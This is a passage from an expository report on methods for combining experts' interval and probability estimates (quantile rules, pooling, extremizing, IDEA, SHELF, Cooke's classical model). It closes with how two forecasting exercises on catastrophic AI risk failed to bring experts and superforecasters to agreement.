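
Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, tested these rules on questions with known answers by reanalysing intervals that people had given without discussion. They repeatedly sorted the people into random groups of up to 64 and applied each rule to every group. They also proposed a quartile rule, whose range runs from the lower quartile of the lower bounds to the upper quartile of the upper bounds. In the five-expert example, this rule gives a range 5.3 wide before discussion and 4.3 after.

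Their largest dataset came from 95 bank traders and finance students, who gave 90% intervals for 20 quantities. One person's interval contained the truth 33% of the time on general knowledge and 22% on economics and finance. Averaging the bounds or taking their medians raised these rates only slowly as groups grew, and neither came close to 90% even in large groups. The envelope's rate rose to 100%. In a second dataset, 25 students gave 80% intervals. Averages, medians and a linear pool that assumed normal distributions never contained the truth more than 65% of the time, while the quartile rule reached 81.5% with eight people.

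The quartile rule worked well because the overprecision was severe. In a third set, 63 business students forecast stock prices, and their 90% intervals already contained the truth 82% of the time. With groups of four or more, intervals combined by the quartile rule or the linear pool contained the truth more than 90% of the time, and the envelope reached 99.4% with eight people. Taking medians worked best. Park and Budescu recommend the quartile rule when most judges are highly overconfident, medians when overconfidence is mild, and the envelope when only a few forecasters are available.

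The study did not examine width systematically, because its questions used units that ranged from years to millions of customers. On the two questions it did examine, the envelope became far wider as groups grew, while the ranges from averaging and the quartile rule stayed about the same width. On a rescaled version of the interval score for the same two questions, the envelope got rapidly worse with group size, and the quartile rule and medians did best. The envelope's high hit rate therefore came from ranges too wide to be of much use.

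These results may not apply to a panel that has already discussed its estimates. Park and Budescu's judges worked independently, so their bounds were spread out, and the quartile rule uses that spread to widen the range. If the judges' bounds had converged first, the quartile rule would have given nearly the same range as plain averaging.

### Whether to average probabilities or quantiles

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) argued for quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They showed that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool, which averages probabilities, but always has a lower variance. On forecasts of economic growth and inflation from a survey of professional forecasters, the quantile average did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. The second result is surprising because the quantile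 average was even narrower. They say its shape makes this possible.

Expert panels have given nearly the opposite result. Cooke analysed 49 panels held since 2006, in which 530 experts also answered 580 test questions from their own fields with known answers. For each panel, he tested whether the true answers fell in the combined distributions about as often as they should. The equal-weight linear pool failed this test in 2 panels and the quantile average in 28. In 15 of those 28, a calibrated forecaster would produce a mismatch that large less than 0.1% of the time. The quantile average's median was also less accurate, with a typical error of 63% of the true value, against 43% for the linear pool's median.

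Cooke's test is better at catching ranges that are too narrow than ranges that are too wide. The panels averaged about 12 test questions each, and a calibrated panel's 90% ranges would contain all 12 answers 28% of the time, so a panel whose ranges were twice as wide as necessary could easily pass. The linear pool scored less than half as high as the quantile average on Cooke's measure of informativeness, so its accuracy came with wider ranges. Even so, quantile averaging failed the test in 28 of 49 panels, which is a serious problem, and these panels resemble AI risk panels more closely than a regular survey of economic forecasters does.

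Cooke also looked for features that could warn an organiser in advance that the quantile average would do badly. Neither the number of experts nor the number of test questions was closely related to how badly it did. In a panel on oil, the linear pool passed the test comfortably and the quantile average failed by a very wide margin. In a panel on the relation between intelligence and earnings, both passed. Experts' intervals failed to overlap in both panels, so an organiser could tell the two cases apart only by knowing the true answers.

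Results from other fields are mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, compared quantile averaging with the linear pool on weekly forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths by many research teams. Quantile averaging scored 5.5% better for the country as a whole but 5% worse on average across all 52 national and state series. Their own method, which averages at an angle between the two rules and fits that angle to past data, scored slightly better than the linear pool on the state series. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combined 90 methods of forecasting financial losses, and the linear pool was one of only three combining rules that passed every calibration test. Quantile averaging can also give ranges that are too wide, as *CALQA* (2026) notes was mostly the case when interval endpoints were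 averaged in the M4, a large forecasting competition.

These differences depend partly on how overconfident the forecasts are. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the linear pool's intervals tend to be too wide for short-term disease forecasts. For longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best. Panels on new technologies usually face long horizons and get little feedback, so their experts are probably more like the overconfident models. That favours the linear pool, preferably computed from members' estimates before discussion as well as from their final ones.

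### Combining probabilities of a single event

When each expert gives one probability for a yes-or-no event, the linear pool is the mean of those probabilities. The logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the experts' odds, converted back to a probability. An expert's odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the geometric mean of *n* experts' odds is the *n*th root of their product.

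Aggregation rules can give very different results when experts disagree about a small risk. In one AI forecasting exercise, two opposing groups put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. The mean is about 10%, and so is the median, because the median of two figures is by convention their midpoint. The geometric mean of the odds, 0.25 and 0.0012, is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

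| Two estimates | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 40% and 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% and 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, so a tenfold cut in the lower one hardly changes it. The same cut reduces the geometric mean of odds by more than two thirds, because that mean responds to proportional changes in either estimate. It is therefore sensitive to small differences between tiny probabilities, which people find hard to judge, and a single estimate of 0% makes the panel's result 0%.

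The median of a larger panel can jump when one member changes their estimate. If 11 members say 20% and 10 say 0.12%, the median is 20%. If one member switches from 20% to 0.12%, the median falls to 0.12%, while the mean moves only from 10.5% to 9.6% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.9% to 1.5%. The median therefore suits a panel whose estimates form one cluster with a few outliers, but it poorly summarizes a panel split into two camps.

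The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the mean of the experts' probabilities when you have no idea which expert to trust. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. This is Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument about the two urns, applied to two experts.

One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the panel combines its estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose all the experts accept that a new test result is ten times as likely if the catastrophe will not happen as if it will. Each expert's odds fall by a factor of ten, and so does their geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. If the experts who said 20% and 0.12% update first, the mean of their new figures is 1.23%, but if the panel updates its combined 10.1%, it gets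 1.11%. The difference is small here, and a panel that thinks one of its two camps is right still has a good reason to use the arithmetic mean.

### Extremizing

Both averages have a fault when experts hold different evidence. Three experts who each reach 70% from separate evidence should together be about 93% sure if the event looked like an even chance at the start, as the odds calculation showed earlier. The mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 70%. **Extremizing** corrects this by pushing the average toward 0 or 1, usually by raising its odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

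extremized odds = (average odds)^*a*

With *a* = 3, the odds of 7 to 3 become about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If the three experts had all relied on the same report, the right value of *a* would be 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) set out the theory behind this distinction in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*. If judges' underlying confidence is independent, given whether a statement is true, then adding judges makes the average of their estimates better at separating true statements from false ones, but also underconfident. With enough judges, nearly every statement with an average above 50% is true, even if the average is only 65%. If all the judges have the same information and differ only by random error, averaging removes the error but adds no evidence. The average may then already be well calibrated, and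 moving it closer to 0% or 100% would make it overconfident.

They cite two earlier data sets that fit the theory. In one, the judges probably drew on different knowledge, and averaging the estimates of more judges, up to 21, steadily improved how well the average separated true statements from false ones. In the other, the judges were more likely to have the same information, and averaging up to 60 of them improved calibration but barely improved this separation.

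Discussion moves a panel from holding separate evidence toward sharing it. If the three experts in the example share their evidence fully, each ends at 93%. Extremizing with *a* = 3 would then raise the odds from 12.7 to 1 to about 2,050 to 1, or 99.95%, by counting the same three pieces of evidence three times. Extremizing therefore suits private estimates from people with different sources, and even then *a* should be well below the number of experts if they have read much of the same literature. Extremizing final estimates after a long discussion may make the combined estimate less accurate.

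The formula also assumes that 50% is the neutral starting point, which is a bad assumption for rare disasters. Suppose three experts all start from a 1% chance, and separate evidence raises each of them to 3%. Each expert's evidence roughly triples the odds, so together the evidence should multiply the odds by about 29, which gives 22%. The standard formula with *a* = 3 instead gives 0.003%. An organiser can avoid this by measuring each expert's change from the starting probability, but the experts must first agree on that probability.

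## Methods that let experts discuss without having to agree

Discussion lets experts share evidence, but it also tends to remove the disagreement that would otherwise widen the panel's range. Three established methods try to preserve that disagreement. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts talk and then answer again in private. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group agrees on a single distribution for what an outside observer would believe, so members can keep their own views. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts need not react to one another's estimates, and an organiser weights each expert's estimates by how well that expert does on test questions.

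All three methods collect private estimates before anyone sees a colleague's, but they differ in what they record afterwards.

| | Experts' intervals and the spread between experts | Panel range |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | Recorded before and after discussion | Calculated from the private second estimates |
| SHELF | Recorded before discussion only | Agreed by the group |
| Classical model | Recorded once | Calculated with weights from test questions |

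Only IDEA shows how discussion changed each expert's interval. Nobody knows which method gives the best final range. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to compare the methods reliably.

### How IDEA works

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They asked for estimates of 14 quantities that monitoring agencies would soon measure, such as water temperature and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. In the first round, 76 people answered alone. The organisers divided them at random into eight groups, sent each group a graph of its members' anonymous estimates, and circulated comments and questions by email for ten days. The 58 who stayed then sent private second estimates or confirmed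 their original ones. Finally, the organisers averaged each group's best estimates, lower bounds and upper bounds.

The discussion is meant to clarify wording and share evidence. One participant estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey tow, then reviewed the data and changed the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of nine, that correction alone would lower the average estimate by 6.6 starfish per tow. It would also narrow the spread, and in this case the narrowing would be justified.

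Unlike Delphi panelists, IDEA participants can question one another directly. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that this reduces anonymity somewhat, since people may reveal their estimates as they argue. Keeping the second estimate private is supposed to compensate, because nobody has to defend changing or keeping their estimate in front of a senior colleague. Agreement is useful only on vocabulary. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, for example, 33 participants used IDEA to score emerging issues around AI and the military, seeking a shared understanding of technical terms but no consensus on the scores.

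IDEA doesn't specify an aggregation rule. The reef study averaged the members' bounds, so its panel range doesn't show their disagreement, although IDEA's records do.

### The four-step question

IDEA asks for each quantity in four steps. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts for the lowest value that was realistic, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the range contained the truth. The organiser then rescales the ranges to a common confidence level, usually 80%. On the reef, the rule for an expert with best guess *B*, lower bound *L*, upper bound *U* and confidence *C* was

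new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × 80%/*C*

new upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × 80%/*C*

If an expert guesses losses of 40 billion dollars and is 60% sure that they will fall between 30 and 50 billion, the rescaled range is about 26.7 to 53.3 billion.

This rule assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range, which isn't true for a normal distribution. One with 60% of its probability between 30 and 50 needs a range of about 24.8 to 55.2 to reach 80%. If perfectly calibrated experts had normally distributed beliefs, their rescaled ranges would contain the truth about 74% of the time instead of 80%, and they would look slightly overprecise. Hemming and colleagues reduced the problem by showing participants their rescaled ranges and inviting them to change any that didn't match their beliefs.

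The main evidence for the fourth step is a 2010 study by Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues. According to Hemming and colleagues, it found that people were less overprecise when they had to state their own confidence and the researchers rescaled the intervals afterwards. Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen reported a similar benefit in 2005. A likely reason is that people who choose their own confidence level do not choose 90%. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide.

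Another claim is that people should give the bounds before the best guess, so that they consider extreme cases before choosing a figure. David Mandel and colleagues tested this in *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, with three online experiments and 550 participants after exclusions. Everyone answered all four questions about various percentages, but half gave their best guess first and half last. The order didn't significantly affect the width of the intervals or how often they contained the truth, and it significantly affected the accuracy of the best guesses in only one of nine comparisons. After rescaling, the 80% intervals contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments. Participants were about 74% sure on average, so the flaw in the rescaling rule would explain only two or three points of the shortfall.

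Mandel and colleagues conclude that scepticism is warranted, but their data are consistent with a small benefit. In all nine comparisons, best guesses were more accurate when they came last. The combined overall results of the three experiments show a gain of about 1.7 percentage points on errors of about 21 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 2.7), assuming the two halves were equal in size. The experiments don't test Speirs-Bridge's finding, because both halves stated their own confidence, but they do show that four-step intervals can remain clearly too narrow.

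For a one-off event, such as a particular attack within five years, experts using IDEA give only a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the probability. No outcome can test these bounds, but Hanea, Hemming and Nane recommend asking for them because doing so may improve the best estimate. They describe this idea as sensible but insufficiently tested, and advise analysts to use only the best estimate in later calculations.

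### What discussion did in the tests

In tests of IDEA, best estimates usually improved after discussion, but the intervals did not consistently narrow or widen. The table also includes the New Zealand workshop, which followed nearly the same steps but didn't combine the final answers.

| Test | Participants and questions | Best estimates after discussion | Experts' intervals after discussion | Coverage |
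|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgman and colleagues | 123 experts in six workshops, 5–10 questions each | More accurate on average in all six | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hanea and colleagues (2018) | 150 forecasters, 155 yes-or-no questions | More accurate for most people | Narrower | Cannot be measured for one-off events |
| Hemming and colleagues | 58 people in both rounds, 13 questions with known outcomes | Slightly more accurate | Same median width | Median group rose from 69% to 77% |
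| Singh and colleagues | 14 experts, risks to two bays | Closer together, accuracy unknown | Wider | Unknown |

In workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, specialists in medicine, ecology and biosecurity answered factual questions about their own fields. The improvement can't be credited to conversation alone, because in two of the workshops half the participants saw the others' estimates without discussing them, and excluding these people made no important difference to the results.

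The yes-or-no questions came from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2011. A typical question was whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Groups of about ten people discussed the questions, mostly on a website. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that IDEA did well there against both an equally weighted pool of forecasts and a prediction market, in which people trade on the outcomes.

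In the 2018 analysis, participants who posted more comments and shared more material had more accurate forecasts, but their ranges were no narrower than other people's. Hanea and colleagues therefore suspect that people narrowed their ranges in response to the others' ranges rather than the arguments. People who know more about a question also have more to post, which weakens the evidence that discussion improved accuracy. Among people who had answered at least 20 questions, those who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate.

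In the reef study, participants changed their intervals on a median of seven of the 13 questions, but their best estimates on only three. Of the 45 people who changed any interval, 25 ended with intervals that contained the truth more often, eight with intervals that contained it less often, and twelve saw no difference. Some people's intervals widened and others' narrowed, so the median width stayed the same. A panel should hope for better coverage without wider intervals, but the gain was small. The median group's range contained the truth on ten questions (77%) after discussion, up from nine (69%). When the researchers pooled all 58 people's answers, the range contained the truth on nine questions both before and after discussion.

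Singh and colleagues decided in advance how to interpret different combinations of results. If intervals narrowed and best estimates converged, they would suspect groupthink, in which members stop examining each other's claims. Narrower intervals with best estimates further apart would suggest polarization, and wider intervals with estimates further apart would suggest that discussion had made everyone less confident. Wider intervals with closer estimates, which is what they found, would mean that members had cleared up misunderstandings and also challenged one another. The scheme helps in interpreting a panel's results but can't establish their cause, because a panel whose members share good evidence will also converge and narrow its intervals, and the tournament forecasters became both more confident and more accurate.

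The type of question may explain why the results differ. The forecasters answered precisely worded questions about events with ongoing news coverage, and discussion could supply facts that reduced their uncertainty. The New Zealand experts first had to decide which threats mattered. Panels on new technologies are probably more like the New Zealand workshop, though 14 experts are too few to support a general rule.

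None of these tests included people who answered twice without feedback, so some of the changes may come from the second attempt itself. RAND's early experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of a second attempt alone, and no later IDEA result in the table resolves the conflict.

### What SHELF asks the group to agree on

SHELF experts also begin with private estimates, but after the discussion the facilitator asks the group to agree on one distribution. This distribution should describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing their estimates and hearing the discussion, so members can still disagree about the quantity itself.

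This should protect the panel range from bargaining. In the opening example, the three experts could have negotiated a joint range of 30–50 billion dollars. An observer who trusted all three equally would give a range closer to the linear pool's, which is about 14–66 billion. If expert C, who expected the highest losses, had made a much better case, the observer would lean towards 50–70 billion but keep some probability on the lower figures.

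SHELF depends on members being able to imagine honestly what an impartial observer would believe. A group that defers to its chair may easily conclude that the observer would also defer. SHELF does not collect private estimates at the end, so readers cannot tell from the record whether the group's distribution reflects what members came to believe. If the group cannot agree, later versions of the method average members' opinions.

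There is very little evidence on accuracy. Hanea, Hemming and Nane cite a 2020 study by Williams and colleagues as apparently the first to validate the method. In that study, the joint judgement was better than the initial estimates of the three experts who took part, but such a small trial cannot show much more.

### How the classical model scores experts

In Cooke's classical model, each expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every quantity. Some quantities are test questions, often called seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The experts should not know these answers but should be able to give a sensible range for them. Organisers traditionally interview experts one at a time, sometimes after a workshop to clear up ambiguities, and experts do not revise their estimates after seeing a colleague's.

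The calibration score measures how well an expert's percentiles match the true answers. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, and for a calibrated expert these should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in the long run. If *M* is the number of test questions, *p*ᵢ is the expected share of answers in bin *i* and *s*ᵢ is the actual share, the mismatch is

*D* = 2*M* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

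The score is the probability that a calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first gives narrow ranges, and three of the true answers fall below the 5th percentile, two in each middle bin and three above the 95th percentile. Then *D* = 20 × (0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.444) = 15.0, and the score is about 0.002. The second gives wider ranges, and the counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so *D* = 0.89 and the score is 0.83.

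The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one over the whole plausible range. If *r*ᵢ is the share of that range lying in bin *i*, then

information = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

averaged over the questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give examples for a quantity between 0 and 100. Percentiles of 5, 15 and 25 score 1.21, while 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. The score isn't simply a measure of width. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, almost as much as the first example with an interval three times as wide, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

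An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. For example, the narrow expert might average 1.21 on information and the cautious one 0.55.

| | Narrow expert | Cautious expert |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers inside the 90% interval | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| Information score | 1.21 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.002 | 0.46 |
| Share of the weight | 0.5% | 99.5% |

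The organiser can also set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight, and normally chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score. The final range comes from a linear pool of the experts' distributions, using these weights.

The narrow expert in the example is not unusual. Cooke reports in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* that only 140 of the 530 experts in his 49 panels scored above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests. The best and worst scores in a study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. One or two experts can therefore determine most of a panel's range, which then reflects little of the disagreement among the others.

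Small differences between scores mean much less. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with identical 90% intervals, which contained the truth on eight of ten questions. They scored 0.83 and 0.39, because four of one expert's medians happened to equal the true answers and the counting rule put those answers in the lower bin. The chi-square formula is also a rough approximation with ten questions.

### Equal weights or performance weights

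Supporters of performance weights can cite many results. Hanea and Nane compared them with equal weights in 63 studies that had at least ten test questions. The performance-weighted pool had a clearly better calibration score in about 51% of the studies, a similar one in 41% and a worse one in 8%. It was also more informative in the vast majority of them. These comparisons are biased towards performance weights, since the researchers scored the pools on the same questions that had set the weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore used some of the test questions to set weights and the rest to check them. Hanea and colleagues note that performance weights won in 54 of 73 studies, which would be very unlikely if each method had an equal chance of winning.

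Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who began the recent round of this dispute in 2015, argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on. Equal weights are also simple and often do about as well. Cooke's own 49 panels give this some support, since the equally weighted linear pool failed his calibration test in only two of them. Performance weights mainly offer a narrower range that is still calibrated, which is valuable if a decision depends on the width.

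The value of selecting or weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions depends largely on whether that accuracy carries over to the question at hand. In IARPA's tournament, groups made up of the previous year's best forecasters did better than other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant in the year that Hanea and colleagues describe in detail. Weighting the members of one such group by performance produced a further gain, also not significant. In Becker's online experiment, accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted accuracy on another. Hanea and Nane therefore recommend test questions from the same field and in the same format as the real ones, ideally about figures that will be published soon after the experts answer. They suggest using at least 15 such questions. For an unprecedented risk, an organiser may find only questions from related subjects,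 and it is unclear how well skill on those transfers.

Reputation is a poor substitute for testing. In Burgman's six workshops, colleagues' ratings of an expert did not correlate significantly with the expert's accuracy, either before or after discussion. Experts largely agreed on who would do well, sometimes after introductions of about a minute each. In the reef study, colleagues suggested 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the typical woman's rescaled 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the typical man's. Weighting experts equally at least avoids rewarding reputation.

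Test questions are useful even to a panel that ends up weighting everyone equally. They take time, and some experts dislike being tested, but they let the organiser check whether the panel's ranges are too narrow and by how much. The panel can then publish its range under both equal and performance-based weights, so readers can see how much the range depends on the weighting.

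## AI forecasting tournaments in which the two sides did not converge

Two exercises on catastrophic AI risk were meant to reduce disagreement through discussion, whereas IDEA, SHELF and the classical model all try to keep discussion from erasing it. In one exercise, participants were paid to persuade each other over four months. In the other, opponents had eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. The two sides finished far apart in both.

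### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run threats to humanity in general.

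The tournament had four stages, which the economist Matt Clancy describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged these groups into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments and made final changes to its forecasts. Participants debated 59 questions, and most spent dozens of hours on them.

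Paying forecasters for accuracy is difficult on questions about 2100, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict one another's judgements. This rewards people for knowing what careful forecasters on the other side believe, but not for agreeing with them. There were also prizes for persuasion. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains that teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

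According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, people expected this design to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and lead the two groups to converge on good estimates.

### Where the estimates began and ended

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the final medians. The AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of AI-caused extinction at 3%, while the superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%. The groups were much closer in relative terms on catastrophes from any cause, at 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

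In the private forecasts of the first stage, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.5% and the AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger concludes that anyone who cares about ratios will see little convergence. He also doubts the statistical test of the change, which gave a p-value below 0.05, because it treats the forecasts as independent even though the participants had argued with one another for months. News about AI safety during the tournament could also have lowered the experts' estimates.

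Dropout was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters, so a comparison of early and late medians is safe only if it uses the same people at both stages.

These results measure only the distance between the two sides' medians. Participants also gave percentile forecasts for numerical questions, but the medians cannot show whether those individual ranges narrowed or widened during the discussion. Some of the final ranges were too narrow, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that an estimate of the price of computing power was already outside the tournament's 90% interval.

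The published results also include 95% confidence intervals around the group medians. These are sampling intervals and don't measure how unsure each forecaster was. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the lower end, and at least one reader mistook this for a sign of how certain they were.

A separate survey suggests that the format of a question can change people's estimates more than months of argument. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the two tournament groups. The researchers then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up that left the least likely events off the list, several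 people picked the lowest figure offered. When Karger gave the interview, his team had not tried the list on experts or superforecasters. Their estimates might well be steadier, since many had thought about these risks before, but the difference between 0.38% and 0.5% is not a precise measurement of changed minds.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Karger thought the tournament's format might have kept the two sides from converging. Participants wrote to one another on an online platform, with no required calls and nobody to help people who disagreed find the source of their disagreement. Some participants have said the same, adding that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working for months and was putting in less effort.

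The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on a study that tests them. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, say the method promises to break deadlocked debates and give a fuller understanding of a subject. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation, by 2100. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

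In April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. The table compares its results with the tournament's.

| | Superforecasters or sceptics | AI experts or concerned group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
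|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, first forecasts | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 12 |
| Tournament, final forecasts | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Collaboration, first forecasts | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 |
| Collaboration, final forecasts | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |

The ratio fell by about a third in both exercises. In the collaboration, each side moved slightly towards the other, but many participants did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The collaboration took much more time than the tournament and gave opponents better contact with each other, but it produced no more agreement.

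The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

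A tenfold rise is a large update, but the sceptics hardly expected to make it. Someone's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *r*

The estimate after a negative answer, *r*, is then about 0.091%. A sceptic was therefore 99% sure that their estimate would change by less than 0.01 percentage points. A negative answer would reassure the concerned group more, because years would have passed without the ability appearing. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, resolving one of the best cruxes would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%.

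The two groups agreed on some large questions. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

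### Why neither side persuaded the other

Poor engagement explains little of the 2023 result. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Karger points out that nobody has evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought the two sides closer when 50 to 100 did not. Few minds changed in the tournament either, even among the most active participants, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

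Lack of exposure to the arguments doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. The 2023 sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading and arguing, and moved by 0.02 points. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the surveyed AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried, but that could easily be because people who find the subject alarming have more reason to study it.

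Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from how badly less intelligent species have often fared when a more intelligent one arrived, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps. These are disagreements about how to reason about the future in general. The tournament offers some support for this interpretation, because people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others.

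Shared evidence does not remove a difference like the one between the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%, which are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. Suppose both groups see a finding that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each group should multiply its odds by ten, which takes the concerned group to 71% and the sceptics to 1.2%. The gap grows from 20 to 70 percentage points, although both groups have treated the evidence identically. Evidence strong enough to take the sceptics to 20% would take the concerned group to 98%.

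The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same starting assumptions cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The tournament's participants must therefore have started from different assumptions or reasoned less than rationally. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that the tournament's result is less puzzling if participants searched for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. In support, they report that people who were strongly worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

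This evidence could also come from people who expect AI progress to accelerate, since they would forecast a fairly ordinary 2024 and an extreme 2100. Karger himself says that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Overestimating how many people share one's view is a better sign of bias, but it is a common mistake, and the sceptics may have made the opposite one. The lack of feedback probably matters under either explanation, because a panel member who is wrong about next year's starfish count will find out, while nobody in the tournament will have to face a mistaken forecast for 2100.

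Some arguments also ended early because one side distrusted the other's sources. Karger recalls experts who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Other exchanges did lead people to revise their forecasts, as when someone pointed out a fact that a colleague had forgotten.

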